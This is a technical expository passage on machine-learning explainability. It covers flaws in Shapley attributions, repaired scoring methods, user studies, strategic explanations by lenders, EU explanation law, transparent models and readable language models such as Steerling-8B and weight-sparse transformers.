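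An applicant who has all three gets the loan. Employment is relevant because employment and income together guarantee approval, but its Shapley value is 0. Adding employment raises the average output by 1/4 if only income is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only savings are known, and these effects cancel.

An interaction index shows that employment matters for the approved applicant, because it gives employment a score of +1/4 with income and −1/4 with savings. For the refused applicant, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at order two give savings +1/4 alone and −1/4 with employment. The savings would count in the applicant's favour, but having a job cancels their effect. For any classifier that returns only 0 or 1, the complete list of masked outputs determines which features are relevant, provided that the analyst averages over all possible inputs. A group of features guarantees the prediction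 exactly when the average output with that group kept equals the prediction. Reducing the eight averages to three scores loses this information.

### How often the rankings go wrong

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one for at least one input. The problem is less common for individual predictions, because each function has 16 inputs and counts if any one of them is affected. It occurred in about 10% of all function-input pairs. In classifiers they derived from six public datasets, the problem affected between 3.1% and 59.4% of inputs.

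In more than 1,500 cases, every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one. One such classifier returns 0 only for the inputs 0000, 0011 and 0101. (The paper prints the function with one digit too many, but these three zeros reproduce its scores.) At the input 0001, the classifier returns 1. The first feature is irrelevant and scores −0.172, while the other three are relevant and score 0.120 each. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

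These examples show that a Shapley ranking is not a ranking of relevance. It is less clear whether the scores are wrong. In the four-feature classifier, setting the first feature to 1 would guarantee an output of 1 whatever the other features were. Its present value of 0 removes that guarantee, and the negative score reflects this. Similarly, the refused applicant's savings would lead to approval of the loan if the applicant had no job. "Irrelevant" therefore means that a feature's present value does nothing to guarantee the prediction, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

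The logical definition also considers inputs that cannot occur, a weakness it shares with the interventional value function. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, $x_2$ counts as relevant at $(1,1)$ for the model $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10x_1(1-x_2)$, because the output would jump from 1 to 11 at $(1,0)$, an input that never occurs.

### Repairing the value function

In their reply to these examples, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula and replace the value function. One of their proposals is

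$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if keeping } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They prove that a feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the refused applicant, employment and income now score 1/2 each and savings 0. For the approved applicant, income scores 2/3, and employment and savings score 1/6 each.

The change also fixes cases in which averaging obscures which feature determines the output. Their example is a model that returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$ and, when $x_1=0$, returns −1/2 or 3/2 depending on $x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, yet ordinary Shapley values give 0 to $x_1$ and 1/4 to $x_2$. The new scores are 1 and 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs, so the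 problem isn't confined to yes-or-no classifiers. *Shapley Revisited*, a paper on scoring the facts behind answers to database queries, also suggests replacing the SHAP score with other Shapley-based measures.

The repaired scores, however, are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature supports or opposes the prediction. A group of features that makes the prediction very likely without guaranteeing it also adds nothing to the scores. When a 200-word review is given to a deep network, changing any one word to something extreme may be enough to alter the prediction. In that case, only the complete review guarantees the prediction, and every word scores 1/200.

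The new scores can also be hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits on which exact ordinary Shapley values can be computed in manageable time, so an efficient general algorithm probably doesn't exist. Their software, nuSHAP, avoids this problem by checking the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. A group passes if the sample contains no counterexample, which happens easily when there are hundreds of pixels and few sampled images share the same values.

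The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues compares the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.37 for census data and 0 for handwritten digits. The overview concludes that there is essentially no correlation, which fits the result for digits but not the one for flowers. The disagreement also can't show which ranking is better, because SHAP measures how features move an average output, while nuSHAP measures how much they contribute to a guarantee. The guarantee is more useful for finding out which facts were sufficient for a refusal, where it is feasible to compute.

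### What people conclude from explanations

Users often want to know whether to trust a model, and rarely ask for a slope or a logical guarantee. Experiments suggest that attributions are not much help in deciding whether to trust it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of them deliberately faulty. The participants saw the predictions with attribution maps, but they failed to identify the faulty models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right.

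The same study found that several methods could reveal a model's reliance on a spurious background, at least when the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to depend on planted signals and tested whether explanations would expose the dependence to someone who didn't know the signal. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a spurious signal in models that did not use it.

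A larger experiment with clinicians gave a similar result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

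These studies show that explanations are unreliable for detecting faults that nobody suspects. A clinician can't tell from a map that highlights a patient's ribs whether the model is responding to disease, age or the type of scanner. If someone suspects the scanner, changing the part of the image it affects and running the model again is more informative than the map. The studies tested image explanations, so they don't show how people would use interaction scores or phrase trees.

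### Explanations from an interested party

In the cases so far, the person computing the explanation wanted it to be right. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where that is doubtful. A developer looking for a bug and a doctor working with a software company both want a good explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant can't contest.

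The bank can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. According to Bordt and colleagues, the explanation depends on the choice of method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. For one person in a census dataset, a version of SHAP and a method based on counterfactuals picked different features as most important. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

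The choice of model can affect the explanation even when it hardly changes the predictions. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably where they agreed. Caraker and colleagues proved that retraining has a similar effect when features are correlated. A provider can also build a model so that its explanations mislead while its decisions on ordinary inputs stay the same.

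The scores in an explanation depend on the reference data. Suppose a bank's model adds points for income and savings, and an applicant has 4 points for each. Compared with a reference group that averages 8 for income and 4 for savings, the applicant scores −4 for income and 0 for savings. Compared with a group that averages 4 for income and 8 for savings, the applicant scores 0 for income and −4 for savings. Both explanations are exact, and the bank can choose which one to send the applicant.

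An outside examiner with permission to run the model could check whether the explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same remedy for a different reason. Bordt and colleagues go too far in calling explanations useless once the examiner can run the model, since an examiner with a limited number of runs needs some way to decide what to test. But the examiner can compute attributions independently, with a removal rule and reference data that the bank didn't choose.

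### The right to an explanation in Europe

An individual applicant usually can't run the bank's model and depends on what the law obliges the bank to disclose. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in European Union law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding in the same way as the articles. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but those users were organisations such as banks, not the people affected.

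The law has since become more specific. Under Article 86 of the EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, a person significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems has a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the GDPR in a case involving the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

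Neither the Act nor the ruling prescribes SHAP or any other attribution method. The court's suggestion concerns how the model responds to changed inputs, which complete and linear attributions can't reliably show. A counterfactual does show this if the bank has checked it by running the model, but the bank could still choose whichever of a hundred counterfactuals is least inconvenient for it. Applicants would learn more if they could propose changes themselves and see the model's new output.

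## Using a transparent model instead

A bank whose model is a short list of rules can explain a refusal to an applicant by showing the rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models instead of relying on explaining opaque ones afterwards.

The argument starts from the claim that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model on some inputs. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones those are.

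Even a model that reproduces another model's predictions may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a linear model can use race to approximate a score that doesn't have race as an input. Conditional removal can similarly attribute importance to a feature that the model doesn't use.

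People making high-stakes decisions need to know the actual reasons for a model's score, partly because they have to combine the score with facts it leaves out. The recidivism score COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, and these errors are hard to trace from the score.

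Rudin sets COMPAS against a complete model with three rules:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

In all other cases the model predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

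$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a further rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm.

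### Where the argument is weaker

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to a simple model that stands in for the whole of a complicated one, but not to every statement about the complicated model. For the lending rule described earlier, "having a job and too little income guaranteed this refusal" is exactly true. A correctly computed Shapley value also accurately describes the average that defines it, and the usual failure is that a reader takes it as the answer to a different question. Calling such results "summary statistics", as Rudin suggests, would help prevent this misreading.

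A transparent model that only approximates the network can also be useful. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a study in which people edited hotel reviews to lower a BERT model's confidence in its rating. LIME and integrated gradients didn't help them, but a linear model fitted to BERT's predictions did.

The COMPAS comparison is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that a rule list can replace a deep network. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Images and language are the hard cases, because a single pixel or word means little without its surroundings. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, and argues for building some readable structure into the networks.

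Many people can't choose their model. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that insurers and lenders often lack the expertise to design a transparent model, so they adapt an off-the-shelf network. Rudin proposes changing their incentives by law. One proposal would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent one exists. A milder version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are, which would at least show how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

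Finally, a readable structure does not answer every question. The three rules show that the model treats young men differently, but they do not show whether young men commit more offences or the police arrest them more often. Answering that requires evidence about the data.

### How the main designs work

An additive model with pairwise terms has the form

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

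where $P$ is a chosen set of pairs. A reader can plot each $f_i$ as a curve and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map. Sivill and Flach's function, $x_1+2x_2x_3$, already has this form.

Explainable boosting machines build the curves from small decision trees. The algorithm cycles through the features many times, fitting a small tree on one feature at a time to the remaining errors. All the trees for income add up to one income curve. Afterwards, the algorithm selects some pairs of features and fits their terms in the same way. Neural additive models give each feature its own small network and add up the outputs. Each network has only one input, so a plot shows everything it does, even if its weights are unreadable.

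These curves show whether the output rises or falls near the input, which the attribution scores in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem cannot reliably show.

Prototype networks are used mainly for images. The network converts each region of a picture into a vector and compares it with stored vectors called prototypes, each of which corresponds to a region of a training image. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the class score. The explanation for classifying a bird as a particular species might be that its beak resembles the beak in a particular training photograph.

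A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction from a layer of named concepts. For example, the first part of the network estimates whether a bird has a red head and a curved beak, and the second part predicts the species from those estimates alone. If the second part is linear, each concept's contribution is its value times its weight. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the species.

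B-cos networks change the basic unit. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, which gives $w^\top x$. A B-cos unit computes

$$(w^\top x)\,\lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B-1},\qquad \lVert w\rVert=1$$

where $\cos(x,w)$ measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. A poor match shrinks the output, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data. For any one input, the cosines are fixed numbers and the whole network reduces to a single linear map. The contributions of the pixels then add up exactly to the output.

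However, that map is computed for a single input. Take $B=2$, $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and $x=(1,0)$. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.36 and the effective weights are 0.36 and 0.48. From these weights, a reader would expect the output to rise by 0.48 if the second feature rose from 0 to 1, but it rises by 1.03 because the cosine changes too.

### What transparency costs in accuracy

*InstaSHAP* (2025) compares opaque networks with additive models on two tabular datasets and a set of bird photographs. For the photographs, the simplest additive model scores each small patch separately, and the larger one scores three-by-three blocks of patches.

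| Task | Opaque network | Additive, no interactions | Additive, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species from terrain, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family, accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

On the tabular data, transparent models performed as well as opaque ones once interactions were added. The effect of the hour on bicycle rentals differs between working days and weekends, which a separate curve for each feature can't represent. On the photographs, the transparent models were still 15 to 18 percentage points behind. Enlarging the blocks from two by two to three by three patches gained at most one point, so the missing information probably lies in distant regions or in more complicated combinations. These figures don't apply to prototype or B-cos networks, which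 restrict the model differently.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* found a similar pattern on four other tabular datasets. Additive models without interactions did fairly well, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly better. More interaction didn't reliably improve accuracy. The $k$-nearest-neighbours method, which classifies a case by looking up the most similar training cases, contained very high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

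These results support Rudin's claim for tabular data, provided the transparent model can include interactions. For a credit decision, it makes sense to fit an additive model with pairwise interactions before considering a deep network.

### When a low-order explanation is exact

Additive models also show when a post-hoc explanation can be trusted. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model contains no interactions above order $n$, then $n$-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $n$ all recover its terms exactly.

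Each term of the model uses only the features in some group $T$, so with interventional removal its value under a mask depends only on which members of $T$ the mask keeps. Adding any other feature changes nothing, so every group with a member outside $T$ has a Möbius coefficient of zero for that term. If no term uses more than $n$ features, all coefficients above order $n$ are zero. The three indices differ only in how they distribute those higher coefficients, so they agree. For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at order two, all three give 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to the pair.

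With conditional removal, the theorem also requires the features to be independent, because dependence alone can create an interaction, as in Janzing and colleagues' example.

The recovered terms are also only values at one input. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on census data about travel and computed SHAP values across a test set. For the feature they plotted, the values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. An analyst can therefore recover a curve by explaining many inputs, but an applicant who receives one explanation sees only one point on it.

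In practice, estimation error can make the result unreliable. On a checkerboard pattern that depends on three features jointly, the estimates became precise with enough samples. With seven features, the interaction was detectable, but no reasonable number of samples gave a precise estimate of it, and too few samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

A transparent model can still have higher-order interactions. The fraud detector is a single readable rule, but its only interaction involves three features, so no explanation limited to single features and pairs is exact. Similarly, a person can inspect the neighbours behind a nearest-neighbour prediction, even though an additive description of the model would need very large groups of features. In these cases, showing the rule or the neighbours is better than computing interaction scores.

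InstaSHAP uses the correspondence between SHAP and additive models as a practical check. If an additive model trained on the same data is as accurate as the opaque model, SHAP is generally trustworthy for that data. On bird photographs the additive model was less accurate, which suggests that single-feature scores leave out a lot of what the network does, unless the additive model was a poor one.

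A pass is less reassuring, because equal accuracy doesn't imply equal behaviour on masked inputs. An additive model perfectly matches both $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ and the earlier function $g$ on every input that occurs. Yet conditional SHAP still credits $x_2$, which $f$ doesn't use, and an impossible input still distorts the interventional scores for $g$.

InstaSHAP's own training method addresses this by fitting an additive model to the masked outputs $v_x(S)$ themselves:

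$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl(v_x(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le k}\phi_T(x_T)\Bigr)^2$$

The masks are weighted as in Faith-Shap, and each function $\phi_T$ takes only the features in $T$ as input. After training, one run of the additive model gives the scores for a new input. On synthetic data with ten features, these scores were more accurate than those of FastSHAP, a network that predicts Shapley values from the whole input. The remaining error measures how badly an additive description fits the masked outputs.

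### Transparent models under the same tests

Attention weights were once mistaken for a built-in explanation, and other supposedly transparent designs deserve the same suspicion. Madsen and colleagues observe that usually only part of such a network has a readable structure. The rest consists of ordinary layers, which can mix or move information before it reaches the readable part.

Additive models have a different problem, which is that one function can have several descriptions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, then

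$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\bigl(x_1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(x_2-\tfrac12\bigr)+\bigl(x_1-\tfrac12\bigr)\bigl(x_2-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

On the left side, neither feature appears to have any effect of its own, while on the right each has a rising line with a slope of 1/2. Both sides describe the same model. Researchers use a procedure called purification to settle on one version, typically by moving as much as possible into the single-feature curves. The right side is the purified version if the features are independent and each equals 1 in half of cases. If each equals 1 in 90% of cases, the slopes become 0.9, although the model hasn't changed. Anyone who plots an additive model therefore needs to state the reference data, just as they would for a Shapley value.

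Two additive models can also fit the data equally well and still be different functions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, then the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ all make the same predictions there. But if an applicant raises $x_1$ alone by 1, their outputs rise by 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. Caraker and colleagues' theorem about retraining applies here too. Transparency lets the applicant see which of the three models the bank uses, but it doesn't make that model the right one.

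Concept bottlenecks can leak, meaning that a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't mention. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A small calculation shows how a linear model can exploit this. Suppose that "has a salary" and "pays income tax" almost always go together, and that a network gives them the values

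$$c_1=a+0.01\,g,\qquad c_2=a$$

where $g$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. Both values look accurate. But if the last layer has weights of 100 and −100, its output is exactly $g$. For a woman with $a=0.5$, the explanation reports contributions of +51 from salary and −50 from income tax. The arithmetic is right and the concept names hide what the model is doing. An auditor could look for leakage by training a classifier to predict sex from the concept values, and comparing it with a classifier that sees only the true concept labels.

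A prototype network computes similarity from its own vectors, and nothing in its design makes that similarity agree with human judgement. Suppose the prototype is a red beak. If the vectors mainly record colour, a red leaf may lie closer to it than a yellow beak of the same shape. The explanation would show the leaf beside the beak, and the viewer would have to guess what they have in common. Changing the colour and shape separately and recording how the similarity changes would answer that question better than the pictures do.

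### Training a model so that its explanations can be measured

Madsen and colleagues find few successes on either side of the debate. They describe three approaches that change how a model is trained but don't require a readable architecture.

The most developed approach is to train a model so that the faithfulness of its explanations can be measured. Andreas Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on inputs with words masked at random, so that masked inputs were no longer unlike its training data. An analyst can then mask the words an explanation ranks as important and measure how the prediction changes, without retraining the model for each set of words. Because this test takes little compute, the analyst can also search for the explanation that scores best on it. Madsen and colleagues report better faithfulness scores than earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy or speed.

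Another approach trains the model so that a chosen explanation method works well on it. The explainer may then learn to encode the label in its choice of words. For example, an explainer that selects a few words for a classifier could pick the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and the classifier would learn to predict the label from the word's position instead of the word itself. A third approach is to ask a language model to explain its own answers. Its explanation may be convincing but false, so researchers edit a step in the written reasoning, for example from "2+2=4" to "2+3=5", and check whether the answer changes. Madsen and colleagues report that the faithfulness of such explanations varies with the model and the task.

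The RoBERTa method works only for models that fill in masked text, which excludes most chatbots. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Madsen also co-wrote, extends it to pretraining with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring masked words. Too much masking lowered the model's accuracy. In a short training run with about 80% of the text masked, it scored 28.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 41.6% when the amount of masking varied evenly.

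Familiar masks also don't solve the problem of interactions. Steerling-8B's input scores measure the effect of masking one token at a time, so they still miss redundant words such as "dreadful" and "awful".

### Language models built to be readable

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts work on readable language models by five design principles. These include aligning internal features with concepts, as in Steerling-8B, and making the model sparse, as in a group of small models from OpenAI.

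Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Before the model chooses a word, its internal state passes through a concept bottleneck. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from at most 160 concepts, plus a remainder. About 88% of the prediction goes through the concepts. That figure overstates how readable the model is, because up to 128 of the 160 concepts are unnamed ones that the model learned. The network that turns the text into concepts is an ordinary transformer, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand all of it.

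An exact sum at the last layer didn't guarantee that the concepts could be used to control the text. Strengthening a concept inside an early version of the model should have moved the text towards that concept, but roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the change. The researchers had to add a training stage that taught the model to respond.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling-8B fell further behind after instruction tuning, the step that turns a language model into an assistant. It then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models scored between 27.9% and 55.4%.

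These comparisons don't measure how much the bottleneck itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data and method. To measure that, Guide Labs trained much smaller models with and without concepts, and concluded that the reduction stays small as models grow. The bottleneck's share of the parameters does shrink, from 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. But nobody has trained an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, so the conclusion is extrapolated from the smaller models.

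OpenAI's approach makes the computation itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand, so that each unit has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar overall performance.

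One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another records which type of mark opened it, and an attention head copies that type to the end of the quotation.

A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close too few brackets. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. Few attribution scores have led to such a specific prediction. The circuits still depend on a removal rule, because the researchers replaced each deleted unit's activity with its average, and they acknowledge that this is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

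Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled individual non-zero weights because small circuits for selected tasks don't show that the whole network is readable. They set each weight to zero, found where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

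| Model | Rule passes on the text used to write it | Rule passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Second sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design as the second | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no short description that passes testing. The drop between the columns is also a reason to be cautious about explanations that haven't been tested on new text. Even a rule that passes only describes when a weight matters, not what it does.

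Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, hundreds of times fewer than Steerling-8B has. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way and hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Steerling-8B is also far from the frontier. The leading models now prove open mathematical conjectures, while the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B solved 49.2% of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems.

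For an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of the two. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Because the sparse model is a separate account of an already trained network, it is still a post-hoc explanation, and analysts have to test it like any other.
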